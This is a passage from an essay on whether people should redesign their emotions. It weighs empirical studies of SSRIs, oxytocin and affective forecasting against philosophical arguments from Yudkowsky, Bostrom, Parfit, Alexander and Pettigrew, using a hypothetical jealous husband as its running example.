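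The tests measured choices, so they don't show whether the drug has the same effect on feelings. If it does, it would be a poor drug for someone who wants to enjoy the good things in their life more. On the questionnaires, the only significant difference was that the escitalopram group had more trouble reaching orgasm. The researchers suggest this too may come from reduced pleasure, but admit they are speculating.

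Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025) later reported a third test from the same trial in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*. In this test, 64 of the volunteers won and lost money while in a brain scanner. This time the two groups were equally sensitive to reinforcement. The escitalopram group seemed to learn more slowly from losses, but the evidence was weak, and they chose as accurately as the placebo group. The scans showed less activity in one brain region when people on escitalopram received feedback about rewards, which the researchers take as a possible sign of blunting.

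Langley and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, people who took an SSRI for a week learned more from punishment and less from reward. In another, people who took one for two weeks learned more from both. The experiments used different doses and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Patients' complaints of blunting still deserve to be taken seriously, but nobody has yet shown how it happens.

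### Mood drugs and moral judgement

A drug that changes someone's mood might also change their sense of right and wrong. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues reported that healthy volunteers who had taken a single dose of citalopram, another SSRI, were more averse to harming people when they judged moral dilemmas. These were hypothetical choices about whether to harm an innocent person, often with no generally agreed answer. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes an aversion to harming others as a core part of human morality and suggests that a lack of it may underlie some aggression, which makes citalopram look like a drug for becoming a better person.

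The bioethicists John Harris and Sarah Chan disagreed, citing Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on Flight 253 who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats. They asked whether he would have done it if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that Schuringa faced no dilemma. Almost everyone thinks he was right, and the other passengers stayed seated because they were scared, not because they thought stopping the man would be wrong. An experiment on disputed dilemmas is therefore weak evidence of how a person on citalopram would behave on that plane.

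Harris and Chan may still be right to doubt that the drug improves anyone's morals. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. This hesitation disappeared in experiments that moderately lowered people's serotonin. If the hypothesis is correct, citalopram may have changed the volunteers' moral judgements by making them more hesitant in general. It would be good for a bully to hesitate more, but bad for someone who already finds it hard to stand up to one.

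The effect may not last, either. Langley and colleagues included a test of moral judgement in their 2023 study and found no significant difference after more than three weeks on escitalopram. They used a different drug and test, so this is not a direct replication. But their result is more relevant to people who take antidepressants, because they usually take them for months.

### Oxytocin and trust

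Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, and it promotes attachment in several mammals. It became famous in psychology because of an experiment by the economist Michael Kosfeld and his colleagues. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the investment game their participants played. One player, the investor, decides how much money to send to another. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Investors who trust the other player will send more, and investors who had sniffed oxytocin did send more.

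Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, twice repeated a different experiment, which had reported one of the most powerful effects of oxytocin on behaviour. In this experiment, people put confidential information about themselves in an envelope, and leaving it open counts as a sign of trust. Neither attempt reproduced the effect. The results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

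*Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to replicate Kosfeld's finding by 2015. A senior member of his original team then joined a large replication, whose researchers registered their plan in advance so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and her colleagues published the results and concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". The hormone might still affect some people in some circumstances, and *How factors of the therapeutic alliance interact with oxytocin neurotransmission in psychotherapy* describes the findings as mixed.

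Much the same happened with a claim that oxytocin helps people read emotions. In the original experiment, 30 people looked at 36 photographs of faces and picked the word that best described each person's emotional state. They got about 27 right after oxytocin and 26 after a placebo. A later meta-analysis found no effect on this test. Anyone who used the spray to become more trusting or perceptive would probably have become neither, though they might have believed it was working.

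### Predicting one's own feelings

Wang and colleagues asked their participants how they expected to feel the following week. Those who had reappraised gave slightly more positive predictions than the others, but nobody checked whether the predictions were right. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and Paul relies on it too when he assumes he would be happier without his jealousy.

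People are often right about what kind of feeling an event will cause. According to *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, they are worse at predicting how strong it will be at first and how long it will last. They expect holidays to be more enjoyable than they are and dental appointments to be more unpleasant. Researchers call this overestimation the impact bias. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main explanations. First, we concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Someone who dreams of winning the lottery thinks about the freedom and not about the tax or the relatives who will ask for money. Second, we underestimate how well we adapt to misfortune.

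The impact bias was once the main lesson of this research, but psychologists now disagree about how common it is. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the usual conclusion too simple, because people in some studies have underestimated their feelings or predicted them accurately. The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues go further and blame much of the bias on the way researchers ask their questions. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, they argue that people can accurately predict how they will feel about an event, and that a flaw in the questionnaires makes them seem to overestimate how they will feel in general. Suppose a voter predicts that she will be miserable if her candidate loses. A week after the defeat, she may well say she is miserable if you ask how she feels about it, but fine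 if you only ask how she feels, because she may be thinking about something else. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the early work on the impact bias, have defended it against this criticism.

Even if Levine is right, Paul shouldn't be too confident in his forecast. When he imagines life without jealousy, he pictures a calm evening with a film. He probably doesn't think about how Ruth will take his new indifference, or what he will worry about instead. His forecast also differs from most of those that psychologists have studied. The voter has much the same emotional dispositions when she makes her prediction as when she learns the result. Paul is trying to predict how he will feel after his dispositions have changed, with only his present ones to guide him. This may not matter much for a small change, since he has had plenty of calm evenings and can remember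 them.

### From small changes to large ones

The evidence gives Paul some reason to try a modest change. Reappraisal would probably make tonight a little easier, and a few months of coaching or therapy might make him less anxious in general, though he should ask Ruth whether she can see the difference. An SSRI is a more doubtful choice for a healthy man, since it might do little for his anxiety and could cause sexual problems. These predictions are based on averages, so any of these treatments might help him more than it helps most people, or not at all.

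He could also stop if he didn't like the result. Langley's volunteers tapered off the drug after the tests. Their final questionnaires, a week after the tests, showed no differences between the escitalopram and placebo groups. The follow-up was short, but this is at least some evidence that the volunteers went back to normal.

These studies don't show that removing jealousy altogether, or raising everyone's worst moments above today's best ones, would go as smoothly. The people in them kept the emotions they were born with and felt some of them slightly more or less often. Even brain stimulation, which can alter a patient's mood, does not produce an emotion that nobody has had before. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for, because thousands of people had already answered their questionnaires. No such questionnaire exists for an emotion that no one has ever felt, and the first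 person to feel it could not compare the experience with anyone else's.

Most of these studies also followed people for only weeks or months. That is long enough to learn whether someone feels less anxious, but not how being calmer affects their marriage or the way they raise their children. Psychologists needed years to discover that a nasal spray probably did not have the effect it was famous for. If a redesigned mind had a fault that appeared only after decades, studies this short would not detect it.

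These results don't show that deep redesign would go badly. The effects of training and drugs may be small because the methods are crude, not because our emotions resist improvement. Pearce could cite the results in his favour, since he argues that we need genetic engineering because milder remedies leave people close to where they started. But he would then be admitting that his proposal goes well beyond anything these studies have tested.

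## Why might people wait until they are wiser?

In *Changing Emotions* (2009), Yudkowsky, like Pearce, looks forward to minds with emotions very different from ours. He quotes Greg Bear's novel *Eon*, in which a character with a reconfigured mind describes several new emotions, including one between sexual love and the joy of thinking. Yudkowsky calls this a fine and desirable future. But Bear's character had help from a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks people often underestimate how hard and dangerous such changes would be.

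In a second essay from January 2009, he explains why it would be just as hard to make people more intelligent. Together the two essays contain an argument with five premises:

1. A short description of a change, such as "stop being jealous", can hide many separate problems.
2. Each part of the brain is adapted to the other parts as they are now, so changing one may upset the others.
3. Some wrong changes take away the wish to reverse them.
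4. Random changes would be bad on average, so people need criteria for telling good changes from bad ones.
5. Finding those criteria, and foreseeing what a change will do, takes the maturity that the change was meant to bring.

If all five are true, then, as Yudkowsky puts it, "growing up is a grownup-level problem", and people who redesign their emotions now are not yet wise enough to do it well.

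The third premise covers cases like a man who loses all sympathy for others and doesn't miss it. On the fourth, Yudkowsky says that if we chose new emotions by rolling dice, we would end up wanting to do what is prime instead of what is right. He means that we would care about something as pointless, by our present standards, as whether a number is prime.

He doesn't conclude that people should keep the emotions they have. He assumes that nobody wants to keep wanting chocolate-chip cookies until the last sun grows cold, although a reader replied in 2024 that they did. He sees two ways forward, both hard. People could build an AI that improves itself and shares their values, and let it find a safe path. Or they could start changing themselves and hope to grow faster than their problems. The first way requires extremely precise knowledge, and a mistake could kill everyone. The second might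 succeed by trial and error, but it might also leave others at the mercy of someone very powerful and insane.

### Why one change might upset the rest

The second premise is biological. Yudkowsky argues that thousands of generations of natural selection made human brains robust only in the conditions they encountered. Selection also tested each part of the brain only alongside the other unmodified parts. Even if a surgeon enlarges one region and the patient does well, the second change starts from a brain that is already further from anything selection has tested, and by the sixth change the brain may have no tolerance left.

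Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers, but have great difficulty with shapes and arithmetic. Yudkowsky uses the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation, which is that the front of the brain is spared while regions further back are smaller than usual, so certain social signals produced by the front dominate. If Deacon is right, a healthy brain region can transform someone's emotional life just because the regions around it are smaller.

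Williams syndrome now looks like a less clear example. The missing piece contains about 25 genes, and researchers have linked the sociability to particular ones, especially GTF2I. The deletion also affects the heart and blood vessels, so the balance between brain regions is not the only difference. Most children with the syndrome start speaking late, although Yudkowsky says they often speak early. Their language is good mainly in comparison with their other abilities. Many people with the syndrome are very anxious about things other than strangers, such as loud noises. This fits his argument, because someone who set out to remove a single fear would not want this result, although the sociability and the anxiety may both come from the missing genes.

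His other example is psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. He says a chemical imbalance so slight that scientists struggle to find it can drive someone mad. Dopamine is still central to explanations of psychosis, and amphetamines, which increase it, can make a previously healthy person paranoid. But in schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic illness, hundreds of genetic variants each add a little to the risk, and the brain seems to develop differently long before the first symptoms. The imbalance may be a late stage in a long process rather than a small fault in a brain that was otherwise working well.

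Most brains also tolerate a lot of interference. In Langley's study, healthy volunteers spent almost a month taking a drug that alters serotonin and reported little apart from sexual side effects. Psychosis shows that a brain can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often a deliberate change would cause such a failure.

### If it is so good, why has it not evolved?

Yudkowsky had been thinking about these risks since he was a teenager. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), he proposed that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer at no cost, it would probably have spread already. He named the law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically increased intelligence doesn't last. Yudkowsky was writing a guide to brain surgery, not trying to discourage it, and he pointed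 out that a change that is bad for our genes may still be good for us. He thought people could get around the law, but only deliberately.

Among emotions, he thought we could probably do without boredom and burnout, since they mainly stop us from spending our energy on personal goals instead of reproduction. He thought frustration would be much more dangerous to remove, and used the *Sphex* wasp to explain why. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times, whereas a person would get frustrated and try something else.

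Someone who could not feel frustration might work as patiently as the wasp and achieve as little. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to keep the part of frustration that makes us think again and block only the loss of energy that follows. Pearce has a similar hope for pain, anxiety and guilt. The plan requires detailed knowledge of how the emotions are wired, which nobody has.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg later turned this idea into a more general test. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved to be that way. They look for three kinds of answer:

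- **Changed trade-offs.** Our circumstances are different now. A craving for sugar was useful when food was scarce, but it is harmful when there is always a chocolate bar nearby.
- **Value discordance.** We want something other than what natural selection favours. Contraception is bad for reproduction, but many people are glad to have it.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection could not produce the trait. A titanium skeleton might have helped our ancestors, but no animal can grow one.

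Suppose a doctor offers Paul a treatment that would make him much less jealous. On a common evolutionary account, jealous men were less likely to spend years raising another man's child. That trade-off may have changed, because contraception and paternity tests have made the risk easier to manage. Paul's values also differ from what selection favours, since he doesn't judge his marriage by the number of his descendants. But he can't argue that evolution was unable to produce milder jealousy, because some people are already less jealous than others.

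Bostrom and Sandberg's test requires only one good answer, and they think value discordance provides it. They list sexual jealousy, anxiety and despair among the emotions that may have helped our ancestors reproduce but cause a great deal of suffering. Reducing some of these emotions would therefore pass the test.

I would be less confident about Paul, because the verdict depends on what jealousy is for.

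If jealousy only protected men from raising other men's children, Paul can probably do without it. But children get jealous of their siblings, and friends get jealous of each other, which suggests that jealousy also helps people hold on to relationships they value. In that case, the treatment could make it harder for Paul to keep relationships he cares about.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) recommend weighing the odds or looking for more evidence when several plausible explanations point in different directions. When there is no plausible explanation, they advise great caution, because the unknown drawback could be serious. They mention that mice engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

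Bostrom and colleagues stress that a treatment can pass the test and still go wrong. To illustrate value discordance, they imagine a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rain. The car now serves his purpose better, but presumably nobody can drive it any more. Paul wants to be less jealous and to keep the rest of his marriage working. He can't learn from the evolutionary question whether he can have both.

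For small changes, experience is often a better guide. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* points out that iodine supplements and coffee seem to work well. Iodine mostly corrects a deficiency, so its success is weak evidence about improving a healthy brain. Coffee is a better example. Bostrom and Sandberg hesitate over caffeine because nobody fully understands what sleep is for, but they also count a long record of successful use, which coffee has, as evidence.

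Mental techniques can also pass the test. *The evolutionary heuristic and rationality techniques* suggests that our ancestors could not have used anything that depends on smartphones or recent mathematics. The same answer would apply to the coaching app from Olaru's trial. It would also apply to a machine for installing new emotions, but such a machine would have no record of success.

### Changing sex for a week

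The main example in *Changing Emotions* is a man who wants to spend a week as a female version of himself. Yudkowsky is discussing a hypothetical rewriting of the brain, not the transitions that transgender people make. Even a new body would require large changes to the brain areas that sense and move it, and a martial artist would have to relearn his skills. Yudkowsky says the result would still be only a man wearing a female body like a suit of clothing.

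To go further, someone would have to rearrange billions of neurons. Yudkowsky thinks that doing this all at once would produce a different person. If it happened gradually, the brain would have to work at every stage in between, and natural selection has never acted on those stages. The new woman might also find her old memories alien, because a male brain recorded them. She might need both male and female circuits to make sense of them, and no human has ever had that kind of brain. She also might not want to change back when the week was over.

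Yudkowsky admits that this is close to a worst case in one way, since reaching a fixed target takes coordinated changes all over the brain. But it is close to a best case in another way, because women already exist. We therefore know that the target works and that society has a place for it, which nobody knows about an entirely new emotion.

The commenter adept42, a transgender woman, objects that *Changing Emotions* assumes gendered behaviour is wired into the brain at birth. She distinguishes sex, which is biological, from gender, which is social. She argues that because we observe gendered behaviour only in social life, we should presume its origin is social unless biologists show otherwise in a particular case. She sees gender identity as how a person wants to see themselves and be seen by others, and compares changing it to changing one's religion. She also warns that belief in hard-wired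 gender can make male violence look inevitable.

Yudkowsky replies that experiments have established real sex differences. He adds that if brains had no sex, people whose bodies felt wrong could construct a gender that matched their bodies. That doesn't follow, because people can't change every socially formed part of themselves at will. A devout man, for example, can't decide to believe in a different god. But adept42's presumption is also too strong, because biology has a lot to do with language even though we observe language only in social life. Psychologists find average differences between men and women, usually with a lot of overlap, but they often can't tell how much of a difference is innate.

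Some other readers who had changed their bodies partly agreed with Yudkowsky. One transgender reader had to learn to run again after some months of hormone treatment, and for about a year their mental map no longer matched their body. This reader agreed that changing a mind is hard, and had changed their body instead because that was much easier. Another reader, who had chosen castration, never felt like a different person.

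### What removing jealousy would touch

Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on any difference between men and women. "Remove my jealousy" is a short request too, and an engineer who tried to carry it out for Paul would soon face difficult choices.

The engineer would first have to find the jealousy, and nobody has discovered a part of the brain that produces only jealousy. Suppose he starts by changing how Paul appraises other men, so that Paul no longer sees any of them as a threat to his marriage. Paul recognises such threats by working out what other people want and imagining what they might do. He uses the same abilities to notice that a salesman is flattering him or that a friend is about to resign. If the engineer weakened those abilities, Paul would be less jealous because he would be less perceptive.

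The engineer could leave the appraisal alone and remove the dread, but Paul's dread of losing Ruth also makes him ring the hospitals when she is three hours late and apologise after a quarrel. The engineer would have to let Paul fear losing her to an accident but not to a colleague, and decide what Paul should feel if she did leave him for the colleague. If Paul could still feel grief, anger and humiliation, he might be about as miserable as a jealous man, but removing his capacity for those feelings would take away much more than jealousy.

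Ruth would have to adjust to Paul's new calm. He would remember wanting to search her tablet but might no longer understand why, and he might have little patience with a jealous friend. The engineer could leave him some way to imagine jealousy without feeling it, but would have to design that too.

Removing jealousy may still be possible. It should be easier than the sex change Yudkowsky discusses, since Paul would keep his body and most of his other emotions. Some people say they are hardly ever jealous, and some of them are happily married, which is at least some evidence that people can live well with little jealousy. But they have had years to choose partners and form habits that suit them, whereas Paul's habits and marriage developed around his jealousy.

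### Small steps and large ones

If Paul only wants to stop being jealous about work dinners, he can leave his perceptiveness and his fear of losing Ruth as they are, and he mostly avoids the engineer's problems. He may still run into unexpected difficulties, but he can discover them one dinner at a time.

The second premise is also much weaker for a change like this. A woman who gets over her fear of spiders doesn't usually lose her fear of traffic. The brain's connections change with experience, so when one disposition changes slowly, the others have time to adjust. After a stroke, people often regain some speech or movement as other parts of the brain take over. The parts of a brain keep adapting to each other throughout life, so they don't depend only on the fit that evolution gave them.

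Plasticity is less reassuring about deep changes. It takes time, so it would not help much with a sudden change, and nobody knows whether it could accommodate an emotion that no brain has ever had. It can also undo a change that someone wants, as when a drug stops working because the brain has adjusted to it. And people can adapt to bad changes as well as good ones. The transgender reader's mental map did eventually adjust to the new body, but the reader then could not remember how the old body had felt. If Paul adapted as completely to life without jealousy, he would be more comfortable with the change but less able to compare his new life with his old one.

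This is one reason the third premise matters most for deep changes. A patient whose antidepressant dulls his pleasures can still dislike the dullness and ask to stop. He might not ask if the treatment had also removed his wish for pleasure.

The fourth premise is true but doesn't count against Paul's modest plan, because he isn't choosing at random. His jealousy doesn't fit his situation and spoils his evenings. Those criteria are good enough for a small change but less helpful for a large one. Kahane and Pearce disagree about whether a widower ought to feel bad at his wife's funeral, and an experiment could not settle that. To judge a new emotion, people would first have to work out what it would mean for that emotion to fit anything.

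The fifth premise is the least convincing as it stands. Children don't need to be mature before they start growing up. They have adults to help them, which fits Yudkowsky's case for a wiser guide, but they also learn from small mistakes. If Paul becomes a little calmer this year, he may be a better judge next year of whether to go further. He would need all the wisdom in advance only if he had to make the whole change at once.

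Yudkowsky's reason for waiting is that small changes add up. He warns that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear, and that a person's goals might shift too gradually for her to notice. She could make twenty changes that each seemed sensible at the time and end up a person she would have refused to become at the start. Ordinary life changes people too, and few people of seventy want what they wanted at seventeen. But a girl of seventeen can ask her grandmother what being seventy is like, while the first person to redesign her emotions couldn't ask anyone who had already done it.

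## Can the changed person judge whether the change was good?

A woman who changes her emotions could at least ask herself afterwards whether the change was good. If she is happy with the result a year later, it seems rude to tell her she is mistaken, since nobody else knows what her life is like from the inside. We trust people's verdicts on smaller changes. A man who has worn new glasses for a week can say whether he sees better, and the glasses haven't altered his idea of what it is to see well.

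A change in someone's emotions can also change the standard they use to judge it. A self-ratifying change is one that makes the person approve of it, whether or not it was good. A man who loses all sympathy for others and doesn't miss it is an extreme example, because he would need sympathy to see what was wrong. Doctors see milder cases in patients who judge their treatment differently depending on whether their brain stimulator is on.

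Suppose 200 people have a treatment that helps 100 of them and harms the other 100. With an ordinary treatment, 90 of the people it helped might say they were glad they had it, and so might 30 of the people it harmed. If all we know about a woman is that she had the treatment and says she is glad, the chance that it helped her is 90 in 120, or 75 per cent. Now suppose the treatment also changes what people care about, so that 90 of the people it harmed say they are glad, rather than 30. The chance that it helped her is then 90 in 180, or 50 per cent, the same as before we asked her. She may be sincere, but she would probably have said the same thing if the treatment had harmed her.

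The earlier person isn't always the better judge. A severely depressed woman may be certain that no treatment could make her life worth living. If she recovers and disagrees, most of us will believe her later self, because depression distorted her earlier judgement. Changed people are sometimes the best judges of a change, but we can't tell when from their approval alone.

### Foxes and vampires

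People's standards can shift without drugs. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they have adjusted to what is available. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she never wanted to. Her contentment doesn't justify the ban, because the ban helped produce it.

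Elster is less critical of people who deliberately change their own desires, which he calls character planning. Paul knows he is jealous and has decided to do something about it, so he isn't deceiving himself as the fox does. But planning a change does not make him a better judge of it afterwards. If the treatment accidentally made him indifferent to Ruth, he might not mind, however carefully he had chosen the treatment.

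The fox's dislike would deserve more respect if he had tasted the grapes. Elster contrasts adaptation with learning, and one sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the obstacle is removed. We could bring the fox a ladder and see whether he still thinks the grapes are sour. This test is less useful for Paul, because a permanent change to his brain would persist whatever his circumstances, even if he had learned nothing.

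In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone could choose such a change. She describes "transformative experiences", which teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Becoming a parent may be one. She also imagines that your friends have all become vampires. They tell you that it's wonderful, that you can't understand it until you try it, and that they would never go back. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because becoming vampires also gave them a vampire's tastes.

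She suggests that people can choose such an experience out of curiosity about what the new life is like. Curiosity may be a good enough reason to try a strange fruit, but it is a weaker reason to acquire a new emotion permanently, since a curious person usually wants to be able to stop.

L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also point out that transformative experiences are a problem for a popular test, on which influencing people is acceptable if they are happy with it afterwards, once they know how it worked. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child and that his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that, when he finds out, he is glad the government did it. The government's influence passes the test even though it was manipulative.

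Asking whether the changed person endorses his new feelings doesn't help, because, as Pettigrew points out, second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. The new father wants to spend his evenings with the child, and he also wants to be the kind of man who wants that. If a treatment made Paul indifferent to Ruth, it might also make him content to be indifferent.

### The nobleman and his wife

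In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he has lost them and asks her to revoke the document.

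Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife could reasonably feel that he cannot release her from the promise. The nobleman is thinking clearly but has different values now, whereas addiction clouds the judgement of a friend who asks you for a cigarette after making you promise not to give him one. Normally a person of sound mind can release you from a promise you made to him. If the nobleman can't, this must be because his wife made her promise, in some sense, to somebody else. Parfit calls the socialist and the landowner successive selves. He thinks a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak, much as England in one century may have more or less in common with England in another.

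The landowner presumably thinks he was right to grow out of socialism. His wife need not take this as evidence that he was, since thinking so is part of how he has changed. But his younger self's disapproval is no better as evidence, because the older man may have learned something about what would happen to the peasants if they got the land. She would have to find out how getting the land would affect the peasants to judge which self was right.

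Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the idea of successive selves supports the young man less clearly than Parfit thinks. If the landowner is a different self, the estates belong to him, and the young socialist had no right to give them away. The wife has probably changed in twenty years too, so the promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that she might even count as the young man's widow. But if the landowner still has many of the young man's memories and traits, he should keep some of the young man's right to release her from the promise.

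If Paul lost only his jealousy, he would have far more in common with his old self than the landowner has with the socialist, and Ruth would have little reason to treat him as a stranger. A man who had replaced most of his emotions might have much less in common with his old self, and his wife would find it harder to decide whose wishes to respect.

### Gandhi and the pills

The nobleman drifts away from his ideals without meaning to. In his 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander shows how someone could do the same deliberately, through a series of choices that each look sensible.

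Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill them. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him just 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist for all practical purposes, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He takes the pill, and can then get another $1 million for every further pill he takes.

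Suppose Gandhi decides, after careful thought, to take five pills. He will then have $5 million and 95 per cent of his original reluctance, which he is sure is enough to keep him true to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about non-violence. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi will accept becoming up to five points less reluctant than he is now, but no more. The Gandhi at 95 per cent is therefore happy to go down to 90, although the original Gandhi would not have been, and the Gandhi at 90 is happy to go down to 85. After twenty rounds, he has taken a hundred pills, earned $100 million and lost all his reluctance to kill.

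Gandhi is now the murderer he refused to become at the start, and he never broke his own rule. Asking him along the way whether he approved of the last few pills would not have warned anyone, because at 50 per cent he would have said that they were fine and that the original Gandhi was a bit self-righteous.

If Gandhi foresaw all this, he could refuse the first pill. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, which means choosing now based on how you expect to choose later. Refusing would keep him safe, but he would give up $5 million that he could have had with almost no moral harm. Alexander suggests that he instead set a limit by swearing to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

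Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate by settling on one point among many. The choice of five pills rather than six is arbitrary. But once Gandhi has sworn to stop at five, taking the sixth means breaking his oath and probably taking many more, so he can no longer think of it as just one more pill.

The limit helps only because Gandhi sets it before he changes. At 95 per cent, he would gladly set a limit of 90. The penalty also has to threaten something he will still care about. These pills don't affect his attachment to his possessions, so the threat should keep working. A drug that changed his emotions more widely might weaken both the threat and the oath, since shame is part of why people keep oaths. Having a friend lock up the pills would be safer than having one hold his possessions, because it wouldn't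 depend on what Gandhi still cared about.

Fixed limits also carry a risk, because people sometimes set them in the wrong place. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to the view that rational people always stick to their earlier plans. On that view, a person who had planned her whole life could never act on a new preference, even a better one. Paul could reduce the risk by agreeing with Ruth to stop after work dinners, and to go further only if she also thinks it's a good idea. An advance directive, in which a patient says beforehand what doctors should do later, would be a more formal version of this.

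### Giving each self a vote

Paul might also try to take all his selves into account before he decides. Pettigrew (2018) proposes a way to do this in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He suggests that a person is like a company whose chief executive keeps changing. Each self makes decisions while it is in charge, but on behalf of all the selves, past, present and future.

In the simplest case, in which Paul knows what each option would lead to, he asks how much each self would value living with that option. He then takes a weighted average:

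value of an option = (past weight × past value) + (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

The three weights add up to 1. If he isn't sure what will happen, he does this for each possible outcome and multiplies the result by how likely he now thinks that outcome is.

Suppose Paul is choosing between coaching, which would make him a little less jealous, and a treatment that would remove his jealousy entirely. Coaching would not change his values, and his past, present and future selves all give it 5 out of 10. His past and present selves give the treatment only 3, because they think a husband should mind some things. But the self he would become after the treatment would give it 10.

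| | Past | Present | Future | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Removal | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

If Paul's present and future selves are given equal weight, he should have his jealousy removed. He should choose coaching only if his future self gets less than two sevenths of the weight, or about 29 per cent.

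Pettigrew himself gives the main objection to equal weights, which he calls the Stoic objection. A person can raise her average by changing her values to suit the world instead of changing the world to suit them. He imagines someone who could either make her society a little less oppressive or learn to like the oppression. If she would like it enough, equal weights imply that she should learn to like it. Pettigrew finds this monstrous. He also gives a milder, real example: police recruits, whose training tends to make them more conformist. A woman who values her independence shouldn't have to join the police just because she would stop valuing it after joining.

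He answers that we may give less weight to selves whose values are further from our present ones. This helps guard against changes that make a person approve of them. The more a treatment increases Paul's enthusiasm for being indifferent, the further it takes him from his present values, and the less his enthusiasm should count.

But the same rule protects bad values. A cruel man could give very little weight to the kinder man he might become, and by the formula he should then stay cruel. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with values that nobody should have, such as a love of oppression, but to apply that exception we would already have to know which values are bad. His theory is about how to choose rationally when our values change, and the cruel man can't learn from it that kindness would be an improvement.

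People often decide to do something because they will be glad they did it. An example from Pettigrew shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She can avoid that risk by waiting three months. If she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. But this is a bad reason not to wait, because she would be just as glad to have the other child. Her future gladness favors neither choice, while her present concern for the child's health gives her a strong reason to wait.

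Regret can mislead people too. Pettigrew describes a restaurant that serves a pill with each dessert. The pill that comes with the lemon sorbet makes you love sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The pill that comes with the ice cream makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. You should obviously choose the sorbet, even though you will wish you were eating the ice cream. Similarly, Paul might have the treatment, love his new life and still wish he had chosen something else.

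### Is it still me?

Some critics of mood drugs worry less about whether the changed person is pleased than about whether he is still himself. In *The Tyranny of Happiness* (1998), the bioethicist Carl Elliott says it would worry him if Prozac changed his personality, even for the better, simply because the new personality wouldn't be his. He also imagines a suburban accountant who suddenly wonders whether a lawn mower and a house are all there is to life. A psychiatrist might cheer him up with Prozac, but Elliott suspects the accountant has noticed something true. If the drug worked, the accountant would probably stop wondering and thank his psychiatrist.

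Kramer had met patients who said Prozac made them feel like themselves. One of them, whom he calls Tess, became more confident and sociable on the drug. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told him she was not herself. Her judgment is more persuasive because she made it off the drug, although she may have been comparing a bad month with a good one. In a later reply to critics, Kramer suggested that our culture overvalues melancholy because we associate it with depth. The accountant may have had an insight, or he may have been in a low mood and would have found something wrong with any life.

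The philosopher David DeGrazia doubts that people have a fixed self that they could betray by taking Prozac. He argues that people partly create themselves through projects such as learning a language or becoming less shy, and that a drug can be part of such a project. He thinks the project must really be their own, meaning that they want the change on reflection and don't want it because of influences they would reject if they understood them. A woman who takes Prozac to become more outgoing may therefore be acting authentically, though she may not be if she takes it because her boss has bullied her into smiling more.

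DeGrazia's test has an advantage here because Paul can take it before the treatment has affected his judgement. But he could pass it and still be making a mistake, because people can authentically choose things that turn out badly.

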